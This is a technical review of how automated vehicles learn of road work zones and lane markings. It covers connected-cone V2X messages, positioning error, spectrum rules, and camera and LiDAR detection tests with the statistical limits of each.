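Connected barrels can measure traffic speeds and report their location, and a flagger's baton can report whether the flagger is stopping traffic or letting it through slowly. The simpler devices that fit inside cones report only their location. A crew may use them just to mark the start and end of a work zone, so a vehicle can be notified that a lane is closed without receiving the position of each cone.

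Agencies want automatic reports because manual ones have often failed. According to the National Academies, having workers enter the start, end and exact place of their work proved unreliable because they were concentrating on the road. Plans can't replace these reports because the actual work may differ. In an example from the same chapter, a plan lists a 10-mile work zone as active from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m., but one night the crew works on only 3 of the miles and finishes at 6:30. A vehicle relying on this plan would expect work on 7 miles that have none, and for the last half hour it would treat an active work zone as finished.

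A roadside unit can deliver the message to vehicles within range without a cellular network. A data feed can reach vehicles many miles away, but it may pass through an equipment vendor, an agency and a mapping company first, and each can add delay. ITS America's *V2X Application Mapping in Networked V2X* (2025) describes how cellular and cloud services now deliver several functions that engineers designed for direct radio.

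A feed can also start with a camera. The National Academies describes two companies, Nexar and Blyncsy, that use software to find cones, barrels and signs in dashboard camera video. Blyncsy could draw on about 400,000 of these cameras in 2022. A vehicle that receives such a feed learns about the cones through communication, but the original detection was visual. Fog that hides the cones from the vehicle's own camera may therefore have hidden them from the dashboard cameras too.

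### From a placed cone to a lane change

When a crew closes a highway lane, some of its cones may contain satellite receivers and radios. *Smart Work Zone*, from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI), describes such a system, with connected cones, vests and helmets for the workers, and a base station that broadcasts to approaching vehicles.

Each connected cone first calculates its position using the travel times of signals from at least four satellites. An overpass can block some of the signals. A truck parked beside the cone can reflect others, which lengthens their path and shifts the calculated position.

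The cone then sends its identity and position to the base station. This link can fail if the battery runs down or the cone is out of range at the end of a long taper. The base station can detect that a cone has stopped reporting, but it cannot determine whether the battery is dead, a car has crushed the cone or the crew has put it back on the truck.

Next, software at the base station or on a server has to turn a set of points into a description of the closure. Shuman, English and colleagues (2020) explain in *Infrastructure and V2X Mapping Needs Assessment and Development Support* that a human driver can read "work zone ahead" and work out the rest, whereas an automated vehicle needs to know exactly what has changed and where the new path runs. They conclude that standard data should specify what the object or event is, where it is, and how good the data are.

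In the United States, the standard for the direct radio message is SAE J2735, from the engineering society SAE. Its traveler information message contains codes for the situation, the area and direction of travel it applies to, a start time and a duration. Coordinates are in steps of about a centimeter, so rounding causes little error. Mistakes in the content are more likely. For example, software may attach a closure to the wrong lane, or a crew may finish early while vehicles still hold a message that is valid until morning.

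The Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx) is an open specification for publishing work zone data feeds in GeoJSON, a text format for geographic information. Equipment vendors use its Device Feed to send agencies the location and status of each device, and agencies use its Work Zone Feed to publish closures to mapping companies and carmakers. The Work Zone Feed has fields for whether anyone has verified the start and end of a closure, which helps users judge the quality of the data. But an agency can publish a valid entry from a plan alone, and an entry can give only the closed lane and its two ends, without the positions of the cones.

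The base station then broadcasts the message. The signal may not reach the vehicle if the antenna is low or if a hill or a line of trucks is in the way, and many radios transmitting at once can interfere with each other. A feed avoids these problems but needs cellular coverage at the vehicle.

When the message arrives, the vehicle checks its digital signature and the certificate behind it. If the certificate has expired, the vehicle rejects the message even if the closure is real. A valid signature shows that an authorized unit sent the message and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the reported cone positions are correct. Forged or misleading messages are a separate problem. The U.S. Department of Transportation newsletter *Georgia Event Showcases New Multimodal Trip Planning Tool* (2026) announced tests for June 2026 of software that detects implausible messages. The test scenarios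 covered the messages vehicles send about themselves, not those about work zones.

The vehicle must then determine whether the message applies to it. A J2735 message can specify directions of travel in slices of 22.5 degrees, which excludes oncoming traffic but not traffic on a frontage road parallel to the highway. To find the right road and lane, the vehicle compares the area in the message with its own position and usually with a map. Dehman and Farooq note that assigning vehicles to their exact lanes can be difficult at work zones, where lane layouts are complex and change. If the crew has shifted all the lanes sideways, a vehicle using an old map will identify the wrong lane even if its position is correct.

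Finally, the planning software has to act on the message, perhaps when the vehicle is still 400 m from the first cone and the camera can't yet see anything. Waiting for the camera to confirm the closure would lose most of the advance warning, but changing lanes at once would sometimes be a response to a closure that the crew has already removed. A reasonable compromise is to slow down and prepare to merge, because an unnecessary early merge usually does little harm, whereas sudden braking for a closure that does not exist could cause a crash.

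### Lost messages and missing devices

Radio links lose messages, but repetition makes up for a great deal of random loss. Suppose a transmitter has a range of 300 m, sends one message a second, and a vehicle approaches at 70 mph, or 31.3 m/s. The vehicle is in range for 9.6 seconds, so about 9 messages can arrive. If each has a 50% chance of being lost, independently of the others, the chance that the vehicle misses all of them is

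0.5⁹ ≈ 0.002, or about 0.2%.

The chance of getting a message too late is much higher. If the vehicle needs 200 m to change lanes comfortably, only messages received in the first 100 m are useful. The vehicle covers those 100 m in 3.2 seconds, enough time for three messages, and it misses all three 12.5% of the time. Sending ten messages a second would solve this, as long as the losses are independent.

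In practice, messages are often lost several in a row. Direct V2X radio uses 5.9 GHz waves, which are about 5 cm long and bend only slightly around large objects, so a truck between the transmitter and the car may weaken every message for as long as the two vehicles travel together. If trucks or hills block the whole approach on 5% of trips, and the car misses every message on 0.2% of the remaining trips, the overall chance of missing every message is about 5.2%. Sending messages more often can reduce only the 0.2%. A higher antenna, a second transmitter across the road or a cellular link would help more because it gives the signal another path.

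Even blockage may matter less than devices that have no radio, have stopped working or send the wrong information. Suppose crews use connected devices at 90% of closures, the devices work at 97% of those, and their information is current and correctly placed at 95% of the closures where they work. The devices would then send a correct message at only about 83% of all closures. Random message loss at the rate in the first example would lower this by less than 0.2 percentage points, so an agency that wants fewer misses should first check its cones and records. USDOT (2026) advises agencies with V2X equipment to plan for continuous monitoring, dedicated staff and hardware replacement, all of which continue long after a trial ends.

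Delays in updating information also affect many vehicles, whereas random radio loss affects each vehicle separately. On a road that carries 1,200 vehicles an hour, 100 vehicles pass during a five-minute delay. If the crew has just extended the closure, all 100 may receive the same outdated layout, however good the radio link is.

### When the position is wrong by a lane

Satellite positioning without corrections is often accurate enough to identify a road but not a lane. Suppose a device stands in the middle of a lane 3.6 m wide, and the sideways error in its reported position is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.5 m. The reported position falls outside the lane when the error exceeds 1.8 m, or 1.2 standard deviations, in either direction, which happens about 23% of the time.

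Cones usually stand near the edge of a lane, where there is less room for error. With the same standard deviation, a cone 0.3 m inside the line appears outside its lane about 43% of the time. Averaging the positions of several cones reduces only some of the error. Reflections may affect each cone differently, but atmospheric errors are nearly the same across a work zone and shift the whole row in the same direction.

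Real-time kinematic positioning, or RTK, removes most of the shared error. A base station at a known point measures the same satellite signals as the cones and sends the cones corrections. The receivers also measure the phase of the signal's carrier wave, which has a wavelength of about 19 cm and allows much finer measurements than the timing code alone. VTTI reports centimeter-level accuracy for its devices. If the standard deviation is 2 cm, even the cone 0.3 m inside the line is 15 standard deviations from it, so random error no longer matters.

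RTK positions can still be precise but wrong. If a crew enters the wrong coordinates for the base station, the reported positions of all the cones shift by the same amount. Software that mixes coordinate systems can also lose the benefit of the corrections, because NAD 83, the long-standing US survey system, differs from the one GPS uses by a meter or more in most of the country.

The vehicle also needs to know its own position accurately. If the cone's position is perfect but the vehicle's sideways error has a standard deviation of 1.5 m, the vehicle will still place a cone standing in the middle of a lane outside that lane 23% of the time. If the cone's position has an independent error of the same size, the combined standard deviation is 2.1 m and the figure rises to about 40%. Many vehicles could avoid this by finding their lane with a camera, but then using the message again depends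 on visible lane lines. For a warning such as "right lane closed in 500 m", the cone's position matters less because the message names the lane, but the vehicle still has to know which lane it is in.

### Why silence does not mean the road is clear

A vehicle learns very little from receiving no message unless nearly all devices in the area transmit. Suppose 1 in 100 stretches of road has a lane closure, 5% of closures have a transmitter that always gets through, and there are no false messages. Receiving no message then lowers the probability of a closure from 1% to only about 0.95%. If 99% of closures had such a transmitter, it would lower the probability to about 0.01%.

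Unlike radio silence, an unobstructed camera image of an empty lane is evidence that the lane is empty. An agency could provide similar evidence by radio with a regular message that describes a stretch of road and confirms that the agency has no closures on record there. If the message stopped, the vehicle could treat the silence as a fault. WZDx also lets an agency mark a work zone's effect on traffic as unknown, which is safer than leaving the vehicle to assume that all lanes are open. Neither the regular message nor the "unknown" label covers an emergency closure that nobody has reported yet.

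To recognize a fault in this way, the vehicle needs information about where to expect transmissions. The U.S. Department of Transportation launched a prototype national map of active and planned roadside units in 2026, but the department is still collecting and checking the data. The map covers radio infrastructure and does not show which cones or signs are connected. For now, a vehicle should drive more cautiously when it receives a message, but it should not reduce its usual caution when it receives none.

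### Radio rules and deployment in the United States

In 1999, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US radio regulator, reserved 75 MHz of spectrum around 5.9 GHz for road communication. Engineers expected to use it for dedicated short-range communications (DSRC), a technology related to Wi-Fi. DSRC did not spread as planned, and in 2020 the FCC gave most of the band to Wi-Fi and other unlicensed uses. It kept 30 MHz, from 5.895 to 5.925 GHz, for C-V2X, which uses cellular radio standards but can also send messages between devices without a network.

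The FCC's *Second Report and Order* (2024) set the detailed rules for C-V2X. They give priority to messages that protect life, then to public safety messages, then to other road uses. The Institute of Transportation Engineers had argued that 30 MHz of spectrum would probably rule out some advanced functions, including messages in which vehicles share what their sensors detect. Such messages could be useful at work zones, where one car could report an unconnected cone to the cars behind it. The FCC decided that 30 MHz was enough for basic safety services and that industry should test the limits of that spectrum before asking for more.

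The order does not require any particular release of the cellular standard. Autotalks, a maker of V2X chips, told the FCC that Releases 14, 15 and 16 do not work with each other, while the Institute of Transportation Engineers expected equipment for Releases 14 and 16 to operate side by side. The FCC left compatibility to industry, so a car and a roadside unit could both comply with the rules and still fail to communicate.

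DSRC roadside units must stop operating on December 14, 2026 (FCC, 2025). DSRC and C-V2X cannot communicate with each other, so a vehicle with only a DSRC receiver will get nothing from a roadside unit converted to C-V2X. On a 28-mile highway corridor in Nashville with 125 DSRC units and 25 C-V2X units, converting the DSRC units cost about $1.8 million, or roughly $14,000 each (USDOT, *Replacing DSRC Roadside Units With C-V2X Units on a 28-Mile Section*, 2025). The corridor's 150 units are about 300 m apart on average, much closer together than roadside units are likely to be on most American highways soon.

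Deployment is still patchy. In USDOT's *ITS Deployment Tracking Survey* (2024), conducted in 2023, 47 freeway agencies reported work on connected-vehicle technology, and most had roadside units. USDOT's *Saving Lives with Connectivity* (2024), the federal plan to speed up V2X, does not bind states. McMurry, a state transportation official quoted in the AASHTO Journal, expects the investment to pay off when carmakers begin installing V2X chips.

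The largest current federal effort is a $60 million program with sites in Arizona, Texas and Utah. According to USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* (2026), Texas and Utah demonstrated their systems in July and August 2026, using some vehicles with factory-integrated V2X and others with added units. Most of the functions were for intersections, such as warnings about running a red light, although Utah also demonstrated traveler information messages. During the Texas demonstration, heavy rain made the traffic signals hard to see, but the radio system kept transmitting their status. This shows what radio can add, but a working transmitter at a known intersection is an easier case than a row of cones that moves every night.

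Agencies are also using both direct radio and cellular networks to avoid depending on only one. USDOT's *ITS JPO at 2026 ITS America Conference & Expo* (2026) describes how Michigan has combined the two along M-1 and I-94. This seems sensible for work zones, because a cellular feed can reach cars that have a mobile connection but no V2X radio, and direct broadcasts can still work where cellular coverage fails.

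### Europe and other countries

European rules leave the choice of radio technology open. An earlier decision in the Official Journal of the European Union identifies two competing systems: ITS-G5, which is closely related to DSRC, and LTE-V2X, an early form of C-V2X. 5GAA (2024), an industry association that promotes C-V2X, warns that different systems on the same channel could interfere with each other and wants carmakers to agree on how to divide the band.

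Some metro lines use part of the same spectrum to control train movements, which complicates the plans for wider channels. A July 2026 decision in the Diario Oficial de la Unión Europea (2026), the Spanish edition of the EU's official journal, addresses 20 MHz channels, twice the previous width. It cites a technical report that recommends limiting the channel from 5.905 to 5.925 GHz to infrastructure-to-vehicle messages until there is a way to protect urban rail. That restriction would still allow messages from work zones and signs.

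Despite these disputes, Europe has 2.5 million equipped vehicles on the road and about 3,000 roadside units, according to Juan Alamo of Toyota. He gave the figures at a conference in April 2026, Traffic Technology Today reported. The vehicles make up around 1% of the EU's roughly 250 million cars. According to ERTICO, a European partnership for transport technology, the European Commission's 2026 progress report found uneven deployment among member states, especially in the availability of data.

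Germany has gone furthest towards connecting temporary roadworks. CINEA, an EU agency that manages infrastructure funding, counts more than 236 roadside units installed since 2016 and about 1,500 equipped roadworks trailers. As a car approaches, the system sends a warning to its dashboard by short-range radio, according to the IoT M2M Council's *German motorists warned of approaching roadworks*. The same data goes to a public platform, where carmakers can collect it for vehicles without the radio. Because the radio is on the trailer, the crew need not connect every cone, but the vehicle still has to find the exact edge of the closure another way.

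A legal requirement to install receivers could shift the balance toward connected devices faster than more trials would. 范 (2026), in *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X？*, a Chinese newspaper article, reports that about 4% of new passenger cars in China had factory-fitted C-V2X in the first half of 2026. The article also reports that India plans to require C-V2X in all motor vehicles, including two-wheelers, from October 2028.

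## Vision tested on datasets, tracks and instrumented roads

Most published accuracy figures for vision-based detection come from datasets of images that people have labeled with the correct answers. Tests on tracks and public roads are less common, and many focus on lane lines, partly because a car with lane keeping already reports whether it has detected them. Datasets can cover thousands of signs but leave out most of the driving, which road tests include, though often with only one or two runs in each condition.

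### Signs, from cropped pictures to rain and dirt

The best-known sign dataset is the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark of 2011. It has more than 50,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, and software has to name the sign in each one. In the original competition, the winning group of neural networks got 99.46% of the test images right, while people averaged 98.84%. Scores so close to 100% soon left little room to tell good systems from better ones.

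Those scores cover only classification. The organizers had cropped each image around a sign, so the software never had to find one and could not report a sign where there was none. The 12,630 test images also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they show only about 420 physical signs, each photographed about 30 times as a car approached it. If graffiti on one sign confuses the software, it will probably get many of that sign's images wrong.

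Temel, Chen and AlRegib (2019), in *Traffic Sign Detection Under Challenging Conditions*, used whole video frames and added simulated rain, snow, blur and dirt on the lens. Under severe conditions, two standard detectors lost on average 29% of their precision (the share of reported signs that are real) and 68% of their recall (the share of real signs that they report). Bad conditions therefore caused many more misses than false detections. A detector that finds 90% of the signs in clean video would find only about 29% of them after losing 68% of its recall.

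*Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) applies the same idea to lane lines. It simulates shadows by changing the brightness and angle of the light, and adds reflections of the sun and streetlights to the road. The streetlights are white and yellow, like most lane lines, which makes their reflections harder to tell from paint. Everything else in the scene stays the same, so any drop in detection must come from the added effect. However, deliberately difficult images don't measure how often a car will meet such conditions, and simulated water may not look like real water in camera images.

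### Work zones and cones

General driving datasets contain few work zones. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University created the ROADWork dataset to fill this gap with images and videos of American work zones. They found that existing models did poorly on them, and that training on the new data raised average precision for work-zone objects by 26.2 points. This suggests that many earlier errors came from a lack of examples, which is easier to fix than a limit of the camera. Average precision combines precision and recall across detection thresholds, so the gain can't be converted directly into a number of cones found.

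Another common score, intersection over union, measures how closely the software's box around an object matches the correct box. It is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so it does not give the share of objects found. *TraCon* (2022), a dataset of roadwork images from various sources, reports a score of up to 91.31% for cones with YOLOv5, a widely used detection network.

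If the correct box around a distant cone is 20 pixels wide and 40 high, and the software places a box of the same size one pixel too far to the right, the boxes share 760 pixels and together cover 840, which gives a score of about 90%. A result of 91% therefore means that the best boxes fit very closely. It does not give the miss rate, because a detector could draw accurate boxes around half the cones and miss the rest.

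Dehman and Farooq's review includes success rates for cones from one study, *Advanced Driver-Assistance System (ADAS) for Intelligent Transportation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2020), which used two color and two monochrome cameras to recognize cones and measure their distance. The study reports success rates of 100% for blue and yellow cones and 85% for red, as well as a successful automated drive on a road. Dehman and Farooq add that the background color may have affected the result for red cones. Cones at real roadworks are usually orange or red, so the lowest rate is probably the most relevant.

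The study also reports 90% accuracy in measuring distance. If this means a typical error of 10%, a cone 50 m away could appear 5 m too near or too far, which is almost a third of the 55-foot (17 m) spacing between cones in a highway taper. Neither the study's abstract nor the review gives the number of trials for any of these percentages, so the two perfect scores are very hard to interpret.

### What a small perfect score can show

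Suppose the testers had tried 20 blue cones and the system had recognized all of them. If its true miss rate is *m* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a result is (1 − *m*)²⁰. The highest miss rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

A system that misses 14% of cones would still get a perfect score in one test out of 20. For larger tests without a miss, the upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. It takes 299 trials to lower that limit to 1%, and 2,995 to lower it to 0.1%.

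A miss rate of 14% would matter on a highway. The 660-foot taper described earlier has 13 cones spaced 55 feet apart. If the system missed each cone independently at that rate, it would detect all 13 in only about 14% of tapers. In about 19% of tapers, it would miss at least two neighboring cones, leaving an apparent gap of 165 feet or more. The true miss rate in the cone study may have been far lower, but 20 successes are too few to show that.

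The difference between the colors would also be uncertain. With 20 trials per color, a success rate of 85% means three misses. If the colors were equally easy and red and blue had three misses between them, all three would fall on red about 12% of the time by chance. The 95% confidence interval for the red miss rate would run from about 3% to 38%.

These calculations also assume that each trial uses a different cone in different surroundings. Twenty video frames of the same cone provide little more evidence than one trial, because most things that could cause a miss stay the same from frame to frame. The German benchmark, though large, has this problem too.

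### Rain and glare on a test track

Certad and colleagues tested an open-source driver assistance system on the Austrian course whose contrast measurements appear above. The system used images of 512 by 256 pixels, which have about an eighteenth as many pixels as those from the Aachen group's camera. The car drove at 30 km/h, or at 8 km/h when a bright lamp created glare. Each run went from a dry control stretch into the test area, where a simulator could produce 35 mm of rain an hour. The lane lines were either flat or structured, with a raised texture for drainage.

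The system's detection probabilities in the test area were as follows.

| Condition | Flat lines | Structured lines |
|---|---|---|
| Night, dry | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Dusk, glare, dry | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Day, simulated rain | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Dusk, glare, simulated rain | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Night, glare, wet road | 0.56 | 0.87 |

Daytime rain reduced detection of flat lines moderately, from 0.88 on the dry control stretch to 0.71. Glare on a dry road had little effect. Glare and water together reduced detection much more, as one would expect when both lower contrast.

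In the paper's table, structured lines did better than flat lines in two of the four conditions with rain, water or glare and worse in the other two, although the abstract describes them as consistently better in poor visibility. Structured lines had a large advantage on a wet night with glare (0.87 against 0.56), but flat lines did better in rain and glare at dusk (0.53 against 0.39).

Some of these differences may be noise. On the dry control stretch at night, the detection probability for structured lines was 0.73 in one set of runs and 0.95 in another. The two sets are not exact repeats, because the car drove at different speeds and the glare lamp was on in only one. Still, when results on the dry stretch differ by 22 points, a 10-point difference in the rain is hard to attribute to the material. The paper does not give the number of runs behind each figure.

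Certad and colleagues also calculated the correlation between detection and contrast. In the test area it was 0.85 for flat lines and 0.42 for structured ones, and they conclude that detection depended strongly on visibility. But each correlation is based on only five conditions, so it would have to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, and neither does. On the control stretch the correlations were negative, at −0.28 and −0.68. Contrast probably matters a great deal when it is close to zero, and much less once the line is clearly visible.

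### Cameras and LiDAR on a wet motorway

Biermeier and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University compared cameras and LiDAR on a German motorway. They drove a sensor-equipped car over nine 100-meter segments four times, on a dry day, a moist day, a dry night and a wet night. They then marked the lines by hand in the images and point clouds and measured how well the lines stood out. They did this rather than run a lane-keeping system so that others could see which feature of a line had changed.

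The average Weber contrast of the white lines changed with the conditions in very different ways for the two sensors.

| Condition | Camera, flat | Camera, structured | LiDAR, flat | LiDAR, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 0.67 | 0.63 | 3.33 | 2.09 |
| Dry night | 4.98 | 4.87 | 3.19 | 2.00 |
| Wet night | 1.16 | 3.98 | 0.67 | 0.79 |

The LiDAR contrast was about the same by day and at night, and on a dry day it was three to five times the camera's. On the wet night, however, structured lines kept most of their contrast in the camera images but little of it in the LiDAR data. The paper describes the camera's wet-night contrast as three to five times the LiDAR's, but its averages give a ratio of about five for structured lines and only 1.7 for flat ones.

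A high-contrast line can still be hard to find if its edges are blurred or other objects have edges that are just as strong. Biermeier and colleagues looked for a threshold that would keep 80% of the edge pixels on a line while rejecting 99% of the other possible edge pixels on the road. They divided the highest threshold that met the first requirement by the lowest one that met the second, so a ratio above 1 means a suitable threshold exists. On the dry night, the ratio averaged above 22 for both kinds of line. On the wet night, it averaged 5.0 for structured lines, and all eight stayed above 1. It averaged 1.15 for flat lines, and no threshold could meet both requirements for the four of the six that fell below 1.

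This is better evidence for structured lines than the Austrian test. The flat lines had the higher average retroreflectivity when dry, so brighter material cannot explain why the structured lines did better in the wet. But the comparison covers only 14 white lines of different ages on one motorway, and the only rain was light, about 1 mm an hour. For two of the lines, the published results for the dry day and the moist day are identical to the last digit in all four measures, so the two daytime surveys may not be fully independent.

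In these two tests, the better sensor seems to depend on the conditions. In *Road Markings Segmentation from LIDAR Point Clouds using Reflectivity Information*, researchers drove the Austrian track directly toward the setting sun. The lanes were difficult to find from images alone, but the LiDAR method could still extract markings. On a wet night with little glare, the camera seems to be the better source. Adding LiDAR to a camera therefore helps much more with low sun than with standing water.

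Storsæter, Pitera and McCormack (2021), in *Using ADAS to Future-Proof Roads*, report the results of an older Swedish road test of a Volvo S80's camera. On main roads, it detected about 99% of lane markings by day, whether the road was wet or dry, and 92% on wet nights. With low sun, detection fell to as little as 50%. On secondary roads it was 80% by day, which the Swedish researchers blamed on worn or dirty markings. Those roads also had lines without retroreflective material, and on some of them detection on wet nights was very low.

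### Production cars in Connecticut and Minnesota

The most ambitious road test also had the most practical problems. In *Automated Vehicle and Pavement Marking Evaluation in Connecticut*, Shaon, Orlova and Jackson (2024) set out to measure how new paint affected lane detection in ordinary cars. Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organization, drove eight production models on public roads by day and at night. The researchers measured the lines with a retroreflectometer, which shines a laser on a marking and records how much light comes back. They then watched video of each car's dashboard to see when it displayed the lane lines as detected.

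The researchers planned to compare 16 sites before and after repainting. But a contractor failed to complete the work, painting at six sites moved to the following year, and the painting date at two others was unknown. Dashboard glare and poor video made some recordings hard to read, and satellite positioning often failed. The researchers could analyze data from only five of the eight cars, and they discarded 32% to 38% of the observations from those five.

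The researchers found no apparent relationship between detection and a line's retroreflectivity, width, color or contrast. The cars generally detected lines with a retroreflectivity of only 50 to 100 millicandelas per square meter per lux, and lines only about 3 inches wide. These results are useful evidence that current cars can often detect mediocre paint, but much weaker evidence that better paint makes no difference, because the researchers compared detection before and after repainting in detail at only one site, using one car by day and another at night.

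At that site, a 4.84-mile stretch of Route 12, the new paint raised retroreflectivity to 150–200 on the centerline and 250–300 on the edge line. One car, driven by day, missed the left line in 114 of every 1,000 observations before the repainting and 49 afterwards. For another car, driven at night, the rate fell from 91 to 36. Both cars also missed the right line about half as often or less. On their own, these figures suggest that the new paint helped considerably.

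However, results varied widely even without new paint. On a different road, the car used for the night comparison missed the left line in 61 of every 1,000 observations on a June day and in 161 on an August day, both before repainting. The misses happened in different places on the two days. This change is larger than either improvement on Route 12, so those improvements could be real or due to chance. The report's finding of "no apparent relationship" does not prove that there is none.

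The two daytime runs imply a standard deviation between runs of about 70 misses per 1,000. With that much variation, a researcher would need roughly 30 runs before the repainting and 30 after it, for each car, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 100 misses per 1,000 to 50. An estimate based on two runs is very uncertain, but it explains why Shaon and colleagues recommend repeated runs on short, consistent sections of road.

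Differences between the cars were easier to see. At one site where all five had daytime data, left-line misses ranged from 2 to 54 per 1,000 observations across the cars. This is not a fair ranking, because the cars did not all make the same number of runs or drive on the same dates. Still, the range is a reason not to discuss "camera performance" as if all cars had the same camera and software.

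The recordings also show errors that a retroreflectivity measurement would not predict. One car stopped detecting the left line when the line changed from double yellow to broken white, and the dashboard showed it as detected again about three seconds later. Other cars stopped detecting lines where the lane widened or an object lay on the marking. A car apparently mistook a pavement joint for a lane line in one place and a raised curb for a lane line in another.

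In 2025, MnDOT, Minnesota's transportation department, also reported different results for a measuring system and for cars. The camera-based measuring system tracked lines better at night when the stripes were longer and the gaps shorter, or when black paint followed each white stripe. The data from four test vehicles with driver assistance showed only whether tracking was adequate. Line width, the ratio of stripe to gap and the contrast pattern had no visible effect on these vehicles, although they sometimes lost lower-quality lines. They often shifted unintentionally at turn lanes and ramps without dotted lines across the opening, which suggests that adding missing lines may help them more than widening existing ones.

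### Retroreflectivity, contrast and the search for a threshold

Road agencies would like a minimum value for line markings that they can measure and maintain. Retroreflectivity is the obvious candidate because they already measure it for human drivers. One objection is that software detects lines by their edges, which depend on the contrast between the line and the road. A bright line on pale concrete may therefore be harder to detect than a duller one on fresh asphalt.

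On the German motorway, retroreflectivity predicted camera contrast well at night. On a dry road, it accounted for 91% of the variation in contrast between flat lines and 76% between structured lines. On a wet road, it accounted for 78% for both kinds. It also predicted LiDAR contrast in dry and moist conditions, but not on the wet night. The researchers measured retroreflectivity on dry lines, and measurements on wet lines might have been a better predictor.

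By day, the prediction failed for cameras. The agencies' usual measure of daytime visibility, the luminance coefficient under diffuse light, did not help either, because flat lines that stood out more by this measure had lower contrast in the images. Biermeier and colleagues suggest that the white lines had already reached the maximum brightness the camera could record, so making them brighter could not add contrast. None of the lines they measured was close to the German value for renewal, and duller lines might give a different result.

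Storsæter and colleagues, who favor contrast, drove a 2018 car about 200 km on dry Norwegian roads with a retroreflectometer attached. They used the measurements to predict when the car's lane departure warning would detect the right edge line, and 92% to 98% of the predictions were correct. These percentages include correct predictions that the system would miss the line, so they are not detection rates.

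In their model, a one-unit increase in contrast multiplied the odds by 1.64 to 1.71, while the figure for retroreflectivity was close to 1. The authors conclude that retroreflectivity had very little effect, but the units make this comparison misleading. One unit of contrast, as they define it, covers the whole range from a line no brighter than the road to one infinitely brighter. A unit of retroreflectivity is one millicandela, and lines differ by hundreds of millicandelas. If each millicandela multiplied the odds by 1.006, an increase of 100 would multiply them by 1.8.

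Storsæter and colleagues also compared the measurements in a way that does not depend on units, by plotting how well each one separated detected from undetected lines at every possible threshold. The result was less clear. By day, neither contrast nor retroreflectivity separated the lines well. At night, both did better, especially on county roads. The strongest predictor in the model was the car's speed, but the researchers attribute this mainly to the way their instruments recorded data, so it does not mean that cars detect lines better at higher speeds.

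At night, most of the light on the road comes from the car, and the pavement's retroreflectivity varied only slightly in the German measurements, so a more retroreflective line almost always has more contrast. By day, the sky lights the line and the road alike, so retroreflectivity is a poor predictor of the contrast a camera will get. It seems sensible for agencies to keep measuring retroreflectivity for night driving and to add a measure of contrast for the day.

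A single minimum contrast ratio is much harder to justify. For the same car, the Norwegian data gave night thresholds of 2.74 to 1 on the freeway and 8 to 1 on county roads. The Swedish test suggested a minimum of 3, which is equivalent to a ratio of 4 to 1 because its formula subtracts the road's brightness first. In daytime rain on the Austrian track, structured lines had a ratio of only about 1.2 to 1 in the camera image, but the software still detected them with a probability of 0.81.

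Part of this spread comes from the instruments. A retroreflectometer shines its laser on the line from close by, while a camera records light from farther away, so the same line can have a very different ratio in each. Storsæter and colleagues warn that they could not compare their thresholds directly with the Swedish ones for this kind of reason. Many other factors can matter too. On one Norwegian county road, the car detected the edge line many times by day and never at night, although the drives took place on consecutive days in the same weather.

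Blurring makes a universal threshold even less likely. Biermeier and colleagues found that edges looked sharpest by day and least sharp on a wet night, so a line needs more contrast then to produce an equally strong edge. They propose standards that differ by condition, which would fit the evidence better than one number. To set the values, agencies would first need to test detection on many more lines and cars.

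The US minimum of 50 millicandelas for faster roads may be reasonable for maintenance, and the Connecticut cars often detected lines only slightly brighter than that. Certad and colleagues endorse a recommendation of 150 millicandelas when dry and 35 when wet. Their test did not compare lines just above and just below those values, so it cannot show that cars need the higher standard.

### Who paid for the tests

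SWARCO, a company that makes road markings, is involved in much of this evidence. It paid for the test drives in the German motorway study and employs one of the study's authors, while the German Federal Highway Research Institute funded part of the measurements. The paper acknowledges the funding but declares no conflict of interest. Two of the Austrian test's authors work for M. Swarovski, and both use SWARCO email addresses or have published with colleagues who do.

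The clearest link to SWARCO is Tomasz Burghardt, an author of both papers, who has worked for the company since 2010. SWARCO also supplied and applied the markings on the Austrian track where researchers tested the LiDAR method at sunset. Its *How Road Markings Can Influence Machine Recognition* presents the motorway results to customers as confirmation that material properties are crucial. It also includes less favourable findings, such as the failure of the daytime visibility measure and LiDAR's weakness on wet roads.

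None of this makes the measurements wrong, and both papers publish enough figures for readers to check the conclusions. The recommendations seem to warrant more caution than the data. The Austrian paper calls for mandatory structured markings after a test in which they did worse in two of four difficult conditions. An American test that found benefits from 6-inch lines on wet roads by day was also sponsored by an interested party, the American Traffic Safety Services Association, a trade group whose members include companies that sell markings.

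Road agencies have the opposite interest, since they pay for the paint. Connecticut's transportation department and the Federal Highway Administration funded the Connecticut study, and its report states that agencies would not welcome technology that depends on pristine roads. The Norwegian road authority funded the Norwegian test. Independent repetition would help address both interests, especially a wet-road test of flat and structured lines in which neither a manufacturer nor a road agency chose the sites.

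### Why the rates do not carry over to other cars

Researchers usually cannot inspect the software in a production car. Shaon and colleagues had no access to the sensor data or the algorithms, so when a car lost a line they could not tell whether the camera had missed it, the software had rejected it, or the dashboard had not displayed it. The open-source system in Austria is easier to examine, but it is a different product with its own camera and training data. Results from production cars that read speed limits are even harder to interpret, because many also use a map.

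Software updates can also change how a tested car performs. The Volvo in the Swedish test dates from around 2010 and the Norwegian car was a 2018 model, so the manufacturers may since have replaced the camera, the network or both. Newer systems probably do better on average, but an update can make a particular case worse. Detection rates should therefore be reported with the software version as well as the car model, and tests of old versions are mainly useful for showing which conditions cause trouble.

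Bad weather is rare in most datasets, so a detector can fail completely in it and still get a high overall score. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 images of signs, 100 of which show heavy rain. A detector that fails on all 100 and succeeds on the rest scores 99%. Even one that succeeds on all 100 could have a miss rate of up to 3% in such rain, and more if many of the images come from the same storm. The road tests have similar gaps. The Norwegian test took place only on dry asphalt, and the German one included light rain but no heavy rain, snow or low sun.

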